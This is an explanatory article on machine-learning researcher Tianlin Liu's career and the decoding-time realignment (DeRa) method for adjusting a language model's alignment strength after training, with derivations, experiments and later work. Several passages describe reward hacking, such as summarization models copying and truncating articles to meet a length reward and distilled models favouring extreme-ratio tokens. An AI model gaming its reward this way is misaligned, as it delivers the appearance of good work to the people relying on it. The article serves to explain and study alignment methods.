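# Tianlin Liu: Basel doctorate, Google DeepMind and the paper on decoding-time realignment

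## Career from student research to Google DeepMind

Tianlin Liu is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Liu received a doctorate from the University of Basel in Switzerland in 2024 and has published on image reconstruction, earthquake signals, optimal transport (the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost) and language models. Liu is first author of *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. The paper introduced decoding-time realignment (DeRa), a method for changing the strength of a language model's alignment training after that training is over, without repeating it. Liu and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field.

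Liu's undated GitHub profile, liutianlin0121, lists Liu's current job as research scientist at Google DeepMind. The best evidence for the start date is a news item from the SADA group, Liu's former research group in Basel, announcing Liu's successful PhD defence and coming move to Google DeepMind in Paris. The item appears in the group's chronological news list between a 2024 symposium in Croatia and a 2025 conference, so Liu probably started in late 2024 or early 2025.

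### Bremen and the first papers

Liu's own publication list includes two theses from Jacobs University Bremen, a private university in northern Germany. Liu wrote the bachelor's thesis in the mathematics department in 2016, on discrete compressive sensing (recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, when those entries can take only certain values). The 2019 master's thesis, in the department of electrical engineering and computer science, covered neuromorphic computation (computing on hardware modelled on nerve cells) and won a Dean's Prize.

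Liu was publishing before the master's degree, on quite varied subjects. A 2018 workshop paper with Dae Gwan Lee stayed close to the topic of the bachelor's thesis. Another paper from that year, with Arvid Kappas, used short clips of facial expressions to predict when a person would lose interest in a robot. Liu then wrote three papers with Lyle Ungar and João Sedoc in 2018 and 2019 about conceptors, matrices that capture the directions in which a set of vectors mostly varies. They used conceptors to improve the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words and sentences in computers. Two of the papers appeared at large conferences, AAAI for artificial intelligence and NAACL for computational linguistics. A paper on neuromorphic hardware with Xu He, Fatemeh Hadaeghi and Herbert Jaeger took third place among 467 accepted papers at a neural engineering conference in 2019. Liu returned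 to word vectors at AAAI in 2020, with Zekun Yang as equal co-author.

After Bremen, Liu joined Friedemann Zenke's computational neuroscience group at the Friedrich Miescher Institute for Biomedical Research in Basel. The alumni list on the Zenke Lab's *Team* page has Liu as a member from 2019 to 2020, with a PhD at the University of Basel as the next step, but does not give Liu's position in the group. Liu's main work there was a method for thinning out a neural network before training it. Liu and Zenke (2020) presented the method, which they designed to work without labelled examples, in *Finding trainable sparse networks through Neural Tangent Transfer*. When ICML accepted the paper, the Zenke Lab credited Liu with leading the work.

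Liu has two affiliations on that paper, the institute and the University of Basel, while Zenke has only the institute. This is consistent with Liu already being enrolled at the university by mid-2020, though the paper does not state Liu's role there.

### The doctorate in Basel

Liu's doctoral supervisor was Ivan Dokmanić, who leads the SADA group. Dokmanić is associate professor for data analytics in the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science, according to the University of Basel's *Ivan Dokmanić* page. Dokmanić works on signal processing and on inverse problems, in which researchers use measurements to work out what produced them, for example by turning a scanner's readings into a picture of the inside of a body. Much of Liu's doctoral work is in this area, including a 2022 journal paper on image reconstruction written with Dokmanić, Anadi Chaman and David Belius.

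The group's news items outline these years, though most have no exact date. Around the turn of 2021 to 2022, Liu won the university's hackathon on the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' social and environmental targets. Liu interned at Google in Zurich in the summer of 2022. In 2023 Liu presented a poster at AI Quorum, a meeting run by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and travelled to Kigali, Rwanda, with three colleagues from the group for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

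That conference selected *Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport*, by Liu, Joan Puigcerver and Mathieu Blondel, for an oral presentation and marked it as a top-25% paper. It is the earliest paper on Liu's list with either co-author, and both later wrote with Liu again. The timing would fit a project begun during the Zurich summer, but the SADA group's note about the internship doesn't mention a project or a host.

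The SADA group dates Liu's PhD to 2024 in its list of former members. Neither that list nor the news item about the defence gives the thesis title or the day Liu defended it.

### Google DeepMind

Liu probably did another internship before the permanent job. In a footnote to the DeRa paper, Liu and colleagues state that Liu did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind, and they list Liu's affiliation as the University of Basel. The footnote gives no date. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team, so the name suggests that this internship came after the one in Zurich, although a 2024 paper could use the new name for an older internship. It is safest to treat the two as separate and leave the second undated.

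The DeRa paper has ten authors, five of whom were at Google DeepMind when it appeared. Blondel, one of the five, is listed last, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the project. Blondel and Liu were the two corresponding authors. Michal Valko, listed second to last, was another of the five. The second author, Shangmin Guo of the University of Edinburgh, was an intern at Google DeepMind, like Liu.

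Liu continued to work with Blondel after the internship. The ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, has twelve entries from 2019 to 2025 on its *Liu, Tianlin* page. Blondel co-authored five of them, more than any other co-author, including two from ICML 2025, after Liu's doctorate. Dokmanić co-authored three.

Automatic bibliographies merge several people named Tianlin Liu. One lists at least 48 papers under that name from 2008 to 2025, starting eight years before Liu's bachelor's thesis in Bremen. It includes papers on drumming robots and four-legged robots whose authorship needs checking.

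Liu's own pages are a better guide. Liu's GitHub profile features the code for DeRa alongside the code for the optimal transport and image reconstruction papers, both of which are on the publication list on Liu's personal site. The site's address contains the same user name as the GitHub profile, and the site hosts the slides that Liu and Zenke made for ICML 2020, which show both Basel affiliations. Together, these pages connect the student in Bremen, the doctoral researcher in Basel and the first author of DeRa.

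Liu has not discussed AI safety, AI risk or AI governance in any known post, talk or interview. In the GitHub profile, Liu expresses appreciation for the open-source machine-learning community but gives no opinion on these subjects. The profile also features a project on the implementation details of OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on human preferences. The project is evidence of a technical interest in alignment, but neither it nor the DeRa paper is evidence of Liu's views on the dangers of AI.

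### How language models generate text and learn preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and then assigns a full stop 0.8, the two together have a probability of 0.72.

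Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it still makes factual errors and repeats biases. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of good answers written by experts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model is usually what researchers mean by the reference model, the starting point for alignment.

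Having experts write answers is expensive, and it is cheaper to ask people which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect human judgment. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, which produces the aligned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a newer alternative in which developers train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

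The trouble is that the reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained too hard on the score can end up with answers that score well while losing coherence or wandering off the subject. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

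The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the aligned model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the aligned model than under the reference model. It is zero if the two models are identical. The regularization strength β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose training could reach an average reward of 2 at a divergence of 5, or a reward of 3 at a divergence of 20. Each option's score is its reward minus β times its divergence. With β at 0.1, the first option scores higher, at 1.5 against 1. With β at 0.05, the second does, at 2 against 1.75. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and limits what alignment can achieve, while a small β leaves room for reward hacking.

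Earlier experiments, which Liu and colleagues review, showed this tradeoff. Ziegler and colleagues observed in 2019 that models further from the reference model earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge summaries from models at different distances from the reference model. As the distance grew, the summaries improved at first and then got worse because the models overfitted the reward. Developers have generally looked for the best β by trial and error, training a separate model for each value, which is expensive when the model is large.

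## How decoding-time realignment works

With DeRa, a developer trains one aligned model at one value of β and then uses it to approximate the models that other values would have produced. A search over six values of β therefore takes one training run instead of six. DeRa works by changing how the computer picks each token. The developer sets the realignment parameter λ, and the text comes out roughly as if the model had been trained with a strength of β/λ. If β was 0.1, then λ = 2 approximates a model trained at 0.05, and λ = 0.5 approximates one trained at 0.2.

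Liu and colleagues proved that, for the training objective they used, the theoretically optimal models at different alignment strengths are all blends of the reference model and a single aligned model. The method depends on this property.

### The theoretical optimum

Fix a prompt, and let y stand for a possible answer to it. Let r(y) be the answer's reward and ref(y) its probability under the reference model. In this notation, the training objective given earlier, for a distribution p over answers, is

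average of r(y) under p − β × KL divergence of p from ref.

A real language model can represent only some distributions, but suppose that training could pick any distribution at all. The best choice would then be

aligned(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers knew this formula before DeRa, and it is easy to check, because a little algebra turns the objective into

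β × log Z − β × KL divergence of p from aligned.

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero if p equals the aligned distribution and lowers the total otherwise, so only the aligned distribution maximizes the total.

Each answer's probability therefore starts at its reference value and rises or falls according to its reward, and β controls how much. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that answer becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and e² (about 7.4) times as likely at β = 0.05. Halving β squares the ratio, so anyone who has the β = 0.1 model can calculate the ratio for the β = 0.05 model without knowing either reward.

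### How the reward drops out

The general derivation uses the same idea. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y)/β = log(aligned(y)/ref(y)) + log Z.

The optimum at strength β/λ has the same form as the one at β, except that λ multiplies the reward:

realigned(y) = ref(y) × exp(λ × r(y)/β) / (the sum of the same expression over all answers).

The next step is to insert the first equation into the second. The exponential of λ × log(aligned(y)/ref(y)) is simply the ratio aligned(y)/ref(y) raised to the power λ. The log Z term contributes a factor of Z^λ, which is the same for every answer and so cancels against the same factor in the sum below. That leaves

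realigned(y) = ref(y) × (aligned(y)/ref(y))^λ / N = ref(y)^(1−λ) × aligned(y)^λ / N,

where N is the new sum over all answers. This is a geometric mixture of the two models, meaning that it multiplies powers of their probabilities, whereas an ordinary average would add shares of them.

The formula no longer contains the reward, so a developer can apply it to a model that someone else aligned, without access to the reward model. It also works on a DPO model, which never had a separate reward model.

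Alignment researchers had already used geometric mixtures of this kind. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues, including the DeRa co-authors Michal Valko and Daniele Calandriello, mixed a model with its reference model in the same way. They used the mixture during training as an opponent for the model, whereas DeRa uses it to generate the final text.

The derivation assumes that the aligned model is the true optimum, which no real training run reaches exactly. But Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, the one implied by the ratio between its probabilities and those of the reference model. So even for an imperfectly trained model, the mixture is the exact optimum at strength β/λ for this implied reward,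 which may differ from the reward the developers used. A larger λ therefore amplifies everything that alignment training changed, including unintended changes.

### Generating text one token at a time

Nobody can compute the mixture over whole answers in practice. It is easy to compute ref(y)^(1−λ) × aligned(y)^λ for any one answer, but turning that number into a probability requires N, which depends on the sum of these numbers over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens.

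Liu and colleagues therefore apply the mixture to each token separately. At each position they combine the two models' probabilities for the next token and normalize over the vocabulary, a sum of thousands of terms that a computer handles easily. In terms of logits, the rule is

next-token probabilities = softmax(λ × aligned logits + (1−λ) × reference logits).

Softmax divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. The rule works because the logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to adding weighted logits, and the constants cancel in the softmax.

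Generation otherwise runs as it does with a single model. At each step, the computer gives the text so far to both models, combines their logits using λ, applies softmax and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. Both models continue the same text, even when one of them alone would rarely have produced the latest token.

At λ = 0 the aligned model's logits have no weight, so the text comes from the reference model, which corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two models' logits and correspond to a regularization strength above β. At λ = 1 the reference logits have no weight, and the aligned model generates the text at its original strength β. (The paper's text mistakenly gives this strength as 1.) Above 1, the weight on the reference logits becomes negative. This extends the difference between the two models past the aligned model, which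 approximates training with a weaker penalty than the one actually used. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ up to 10.

The following example of the arithmetic is not from the paper. Suppose there are only three tokens, with reference logits of (2, 1, 0) and aligned logits of (0, 1, 2), so alignment training has reversed their ranking.

| λ | Combined logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
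| 0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 2) | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 4) | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 |

At λ = 0.5, the two models' opposing biases cancel and all three tokens are equally likely. An ordinary average of the probabilities would instead give about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, because a token stays fairly likely if either model gives it a high probability. At λ = 2, the third token gets almost all the probability, much more than in either model.

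### Why the approximation is not exact

Mixing token by token does not give the same result as mixing whole answers. In a second invented example, each answer has two tokens, and both models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After A, both models give the same probabilities for the second token. After B, there are two possible second tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

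DeRa gives A a probability of 0.5 at every λ, because the two models agree about the first token. In the exact mixture, the answers that start with A have a total weight of 0.5 before normalization, whatever λ is. The answers that start with B have a total weight of

0.5 × (0.9^(1−λ) × 0.1^λ + 0.1^(1−λ) × 0.9^λ).

At λ = 0.5 this is 0.3, so the correct probability of A is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. At λ = 2 it is about 4.06, so the correct probability of A is about 0.11.

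The reason is that the first choice should depend on what can follow it. In this example, B leads to one answer with a high implied reward and one with a low implied reward. At strength β the two happen to balance, so A and B are equally good starts. With a weaker penalty, the high-reward answer counts for much more, and B becomes the better start. With a stronger penalty, neither model's most likely answer after B does well, and A becomes the better start. The aligned model's first-token probabilities reflect only the balance at β, and DeRa cannot update them for β/λ.

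*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the exact error for the general version of this rule. The correct probability of an answer equals its token-by-token probability times the product of the normalizing sums at each position, divided by one overall constant. The approximation is exact if that product is the same for every answer. In the example, the normalizing sum after A is always 1, while the sum after B is 0.6 at λ = 0.5 and about 8.1 at λ = 2.

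The same formula can be used to correct the error by generating many answers token by token and weighting each one by its product. Hamidieh and colleagues did this for mixtures of two, four and eight small models, each trained on a different reward, with 64 answers to each of 16 prompts. On geometric average, the answers were 1.9 to 15 times more likely under the token-by-token rule than under the exact mixture. The gap was widest for the mixture of eight models at the higher of two strengths. In that case, the 64 weighted answers were equivalent to only about seven independent ones, so the correction wastes most of the computing.

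The exact mixture also brought little benefit. The average reward hardly changed, and in all six settings the token-by-token version was closer to a model that the researchers had trained on the combined reward. The error in the formula therefore does not necessarily make the output worse, at least for a model of 0.6 billion parameters and answers of up to 96 tokens. For DeRa itself, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation becomes poor when λ is above 1.

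### What it costs

DeRa reduces the computation needed for training but adds some during generation. Both models have to be in memory and process the text for every new token, so generation takes about twice the time and memory. For a developer comparing a few settings on a test set, this is little computation compared with another training run, but a company serving many users would need the extra computation for as long as it used DeRa.

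Liu and colleagues suggest two ways around it. One is to mix the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, instead of their logits. The developer adds λ times the aligned weights to (1−λ) times the reference weights, which produces a single model that takes the usual amount of computation to run. But because a network's output does not depend linearly on its weights, this model differs from the one in the formula, and it performed worse in their tests.

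The other remedy is to use DeRa only for the search. The developer tries many values of λ, picks the best one and trains a new model at that β/λ. A search over six strengths then takes two training runs instead of six, and the final model takes no extra compute to run. This seems more practical for a product with one fixed setting, but it gives up the two-model version's ability to change λ for each user or task without building a new model for every value.

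DeRa also needs the logits of both models over the same vocabulary, which rules out models that a company offers only as a chat service. Many developers of open models publish suitable pairs, and Liu and colleagues mention Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The reference model in such a pair is often the base model, which has not had supervised fine-tuning. The formula still works, but a λ below 1 then undoes part of the supervised fine-tuning as well as part of the alignment training.

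### Several rewards

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the derivation to several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This extension requires a separate aligned model for each reward, all trained from the same reference model at the same β. Each aligned model gets its own weight (λ₁, λ₂, …), and the reference model gets 1 minus the sum of those weights. The token-by-token rule takes the weighted sum of all the models' logits.

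With weights of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, for example, the reference logits get the remaining 0.25. Doubling both weights keeps the balance between the two rewards but halves the effective regularization strength, and the weight on the reference logits becomes −0.5. If the reward weights add up to 1, the reference model doesn't need to run. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) later built a full method around that case in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Each additional reward requires more computation, since every aligned model has to run for every token.

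### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Emulated fine-tuning, an earlier method by Mitchell and colleagues, also combines the outputs of several models. It starts from the same objective and the same closed-form optimum, and it also replaces the sum over whole answers with a sum at each token. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to separate what a model learns in its first, general training from what it learns in fine-tuning. They compute how fine-tuning changes a small model's log-probabilities and add that difference to the log-probabilities of a large model that has not been fine-tuned. With Llama 2, for instance, they add the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models to the 70-billion-parameter base model.

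This takes three model runs per token, but two of them use the small model, so the total compute is not much more than for the large model alone. DeRa's two models are normally the same size, so it doubles the compute. Mitchell and colleagues also blended a helpful and a harmless model during generation, with weights that always added up to 1. That changes the balance between the two rewards but, unlike DeRa's general formula, does not separately adjust the overall regularization strength.

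Proxy-tuning, which Alisa Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced, uses the same combination of one large and two small models. (Alisa Liu, of the University of Washington, is a different researcher from Tianlin Liu.) Its purpose is practical: to get the benefits of fine-tuning a large model when doing so directly would be too expensive, or when the model's weights are private. The method comes very close to DeRa in a variant with an adjustable strength α:

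large model's logits + α × (small tuned logits − small untuned logits).

If the large model and the small untuned model are the same, this is DeRa's rule with α in place of λ. Alisa Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers kept rising with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, possibly because stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often.

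The arithmetic of DeRa was therefore largely in place before Tianlin Liu's paper. In proxy-tuning, though, users simply adjust α until the results look right. Liu and colleagues showed that when the two models are a reference model and its aligned version, each setting corresponds to a specific regularization strength, β/λ. They could test this by training a new model at that strength and comparing its answers with DeRa's.

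## What the experiments found and how later work used them

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at the same strength, across a range of strengths for two summarization tasks and at one strength for a chat model. A fourth experiment, on invented content, did not include retrained models.

### Summaries

The first task used a deliberately simple reward of 0 for a summary between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for any other. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a model of about 60 million parameters, on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They then aligned it at β = 0.1 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. As λ rose, DeRa's summaries earned more reward. At each strength, the retrained models earned about as much reward as DeRa and produced a similar spread of summary lengths.

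The summaries got worse as λ rose, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that acted as judge, preferred them to the reference model's summaries less and less often. A model can earn the full reward in this experiment by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length. The retrained models declined in the same way, so DeRa reproduced their reward hacking as well as their rewards. A developer using DeRa to choose β can therefore see the decline before starting a training run.

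The second, more realistic task used Reddit posts with short summaries and a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. Both the language model and the reward model were T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. Liu and colleagues again trained at β = 0.1 and tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. They had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts and randomized the order of each pair because AI judges can favour one position.

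Several settings above λ = 1 beat the original aligned model, which suggested that the original penalty, β = 0.1, was too strong. Retraining confirmed this, and the retrained models' win rates stayed close to DeRa's even at high λ. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, the results suggested that the original penalty was too weak. DeRa's results again correlated with those of the retrained models.

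A different measure in the appendix is less favourable to DeRa. Liu and colleagues took pairs of existing summaries and checked how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. DeRa and retraining agreed closely at low λ, but the gap widened as λ grew.

The approximation error can explain why the two measures disagree. The pairwise test depends on the probabilities of whole summaries, which DeRa only approximates, less accurately at high λ. A judge sees only the generated text, which can still be good when the probabilities are inaccurate. DeRa therefore seems safer for choosing a strength than for estimating how likely a retrained model is to give a particular answer.

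### A chat model that lost its maths

Zephyr-7b is an open chat model based on Mistral 7B. Its developers aligned it with DPO at β = 0.1 and published the models from before and after alignment, so Liu and colleagues could apply DeRa without any training. They tried λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

The original setting was already close to the best, but the score at λ = 0.5 was almost as high. Alignment training often weakens mathematical reasoning, so the researchers guessed that a stronger penalty would preserve more of it without making conversation much worse. They trained a new model at β = 0.2, the strength that corresponds to λ = 0.5. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original model. The new model's results on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of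 open models, were as follows.

| Test | Reference model | Original, β = 0.1 | Retrained, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 36.47 | 12.74 | 30.02 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.58 | 57.45 | 54.72 |
| ARC (science questions) | 57.42 | 62.03 | 61.77 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.23 | 84.36 | 84.04 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.42 | 61.07 | 61.79 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 77.58 | 77.74 | 76.95 |
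| Average | 59.78 | 59.23 | 61.55 |

The original alignment had cut Zephyr's maths score by about two thirds. The retrained model recovered nearly three quarters of that loss and kept four fifths of the gain on TruthfulQA. The higher average comes entirely from maths, since the average of the other five tests fell slightly, from 68.5 to 67.9.

This is probably the paper's most practical result, because one low-compute sweep and one training run produced a model with a better balance of abilities. But only the retrained model has leaderboard scores, so it is unclear whether the DeRa mixture itself would have scored about 30 on maths. The two Zephyr models and Liu's code for DeRa are public, so others can check this part of the work more easily than the experiments with PaLM 2.

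### Invented arguments and incoherent text

In the fourth experiment, a model had to turn a list of arguments for and against something into natural prose without adding any of its own. Liu and colleagues trained one PaLM 2 model to detect added content, using 723 human-rated examples for training, 242 for validation and 223 for evaluation. On the evaluation examples, it separated faithful from unfaithful texts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then used this detector as the reward for aligning a second PaLM 2 model at β = 0.1. That stage had only 91 examples, 60 of them for training.

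Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.011 to 10 and published sample answers about forgiving student debt. At λ = 0.011, close to the reference model, the answer included a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the two arguments supplied. At λ = 2, the answer kept to those arguments. At λ = 5, the model copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

The evidence is qualitative. The paper includes the prompt for an AI rater that checked for added arguments, but doesn't report how often the model invented them at different values of λ. Without retrained models for comparison, readers also can't tell why the text broke down at λ = 5. A model trained at β = 0.02 might have hacked the reward in the same way, or DeRa's approximation might have caused the problem. Zephyr's answers also lost coherence at the highest λ in the paper's examples.

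### Tests on newer models

T5, PaLM 2 and Mistral 7B were small or old models by 2026, and the quality comparisons relied on AI judges. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closest to an independent test of DeRa on somewhat newer models in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They fine-tuned four open models on conversations, aligned them with DPO, and applied DeRa at λ = 2. The table shows results on two benchmarks in which AI judges compare a model's answers with another model's. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

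| Model | Arena-Hard win rate (%), DPO | Arena-Hard win rate (%), DeRa | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%), DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%), DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.6 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 19.8 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5 | 58.0 | 25.2 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 28.6 |

DeRa clearly improved the two larger models and mostly made the two smaller ones worse. The AlpacaEval figures for the smaller models may be unreliable, though. Both models have the same DeRa results to two decimal places, with and without the length correction, which looks like a copying error.

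Another table in the same paper allows a comparison between DeRa and retraining. The Qwen2.5 7B model's DPO scores match those of a run at β = 0.01, so λ = 2 corresponds to a strength of 0.005. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model at 0.005 with the same learning rate (the size of the steps in training). It scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard and 26.9 on AlpacaEval, far below DeRa's 58.0 and 36.5. DeRa performed better here, but it poorly predicted the results of retraining.

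This is probably because β alone does not determine the result of a real training run. The model at β = 0.005 scored only 9.7 on Arena-Hard when the learning rate was ten times higher. DeRa's formula describes the theoretical optimum at each regularization strength, and a DPO run of fixed length may stop well short of it.

Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar weakness in DPO models when they used an extended version of DeRa's rule to predict the result of training on a combination of rewards. They divided each prediction's distance from a model trained on that combination by the reference model's distance from the same trained model. For models trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers, using simple, computable rewards, the median ratio was 0.24, and all 32 predictions were closer than the reference model. For DPO models with the same rewards, the median was 1.05, and only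 13 of 32 were closer. The DPO predictions still earned about the same reward as the trained models but behaved differently. The researchers used small models and have not tested larger ones or longer training.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that even a perfectly aligned model inherits the reference model's biases. An answer with a higher reward can still be less likely than one with a lower reward if the reference model gave it a much lower probability. Retraining at another β changes the balance between reward and reference model but never removes this influence, and the same is true of DeRa, which imitates retraining.

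Their alternative uses the same two models. At each step, it considers only tokens that the aligned model finds reasonably likely, and picks the one whose probability alignment training raised by the largest factor. Without that filter, which is meant to keep the text coherent, the method would be equivalent to using DeRa with an infinitely large λ and always taking the top-scoring token. On six preference datasets and four Llama and Qwen models, the method always earned a higher average reward than taking the DPO model's most likely token. This suggests that DeRa's trouble at high λ comes partly from implausible tokens, which a filter can exclude.

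### Training a model on the mixture

Zhu and colleagues avoid DeRa's doubled computation by training a single model to imitate the mixture. They choose λ, combine the logits as in DeRa, and adjust the reference model until its next-token probabilities are close to the combined ones. The resulting model needs only the usual amount of computation to run, but its λ is fixed.

They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such models write long chains of thought before answering, which takes a lot of computation. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on maths problems for 3,800 GPU hours. It gave shorter and more accurate answers. Imitating the mixture took only 200 training steps. The table shows accuracy on two maths tests and the reduction in tokens across three.

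| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Fewer tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.00 | 80.23 | – |
| DeepScaleR (aligned) | 37.50 | 85.20 | 33.86 |
| Mixture, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 85.20 | 37.48 |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 81.58 | 50.83 |
| Mixture, λ = 2, repeated | 29.17 | 81.35 | 54.63 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasize the last row, a 54.63% cut in tokens without loss of performance. This roughly holds against the reference model, although the AIME score is slightly lower. But the model in that row is much less accurate than DeepScaleR, which already used a third fewer tokens than the reference model. λ = 1.5 seems more useful, because it at least matched DeepScaleR's accuracy on all three tests while using fewer tokens.

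To get the last row, they replaced the aligned model with the model trained at λ = 2 and repeated the process. In theory this equals a single round at λ = 4, since each round doubles the logarithm of the ratio to the reference model. But the resulting model's answers were shorter than those from a single round at λ = 5, so the trained models do not match the mixture exactly. Another repetition cut AIME accuracy to 14.58%.

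The same paper describes a way to keep λ adjustable in one model. The researchers add a trainable copy of the model's bottom layer, run each input through the network with and without it, and mix the two sets of logits. The method needs few extra weights, but it doubles the memory for stored context and slows generation. With Qwen2.5 7B at λ = 2, the method scored 50.3 on Arena-Hard, above DPO but below DeRa's 58.0.

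Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, arrived at the same mixture from research on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. (This Liu is Weijie Liu of Tencent.) They trained versions of Qwen3-4B to specialise in maths and programming, then taught the original model to imitate mixtures of itself and a specialist. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the model's accuracy and answer length rose steadily towards the specialist's. At λ = 1.25 it outperformed the specialist, averaging 48.0% against 46.0% on four maths competitions and 62.1% against 61.2% on three programming tests. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model hacking the implied reward by favouring tokens with extreme probability ratios. *D²-OPD* (November 2026) continues the work on targets above λ = 1.

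These results support a modest amount of extrapolation. The best settings here were 1.25 and 1.5, well below the 5 and 10 that Liu and colleagues also tried.

### Image models

Diffusion models make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies DeRa's mixture to those steps. At each step, the reference and aligned models each predict a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for the slightly cleaner image. For λ between 0 and 1, multiplying powers of these two distributions gives another Gaussian, so the computer can sample from it directly. If both have the same variance, the new mean is λ times the aligned mean plus (1−λ) times the reference mean. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues had adapted realignment to a different mathematical description of diffusion.

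Manujith and colleagues aligned the image model SDXL at six strengths from β = 500 to 10,000 and used each version to approximate the others on 500 prompts. They scored the images with three automatic measures of human appeal and fit to the prompt. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the mean score on every measure, for both SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These percentages make the method look more precise than it is, because the retrained models hardly differed from each other. On PickScore, a measure of appeal to people, the version at β = 2,000 scored 0.2313, and those at 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 scored between 0.2308 and 0.2312. Assuming no change would have been about as accurate as using DeRaDiff. Weaker penalties are a harder test. At β = 500 the retrained model's score dropped to 0.2273, and DeRaDiff overestimated the drop, giving 0.2243. At β = 1,000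 DeRaDiff gave 0.2296, although the retrained model's score had not dropped.

The sample images are more persuasive. DeRaDiff used the version at β = 500, which had hacked its reward, to produce images that recovered much of the detail and style of the version at 2,000. The researchers caution that some approximations differ visibly from the retrained model's images even when the scores match. One alignment run for SDXL took about 336 GPU hours, so replacing five runs with one saves roughly 1,300 GPU hours. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) cites both DeRa and DeRaDiff.

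### Weakening alignment

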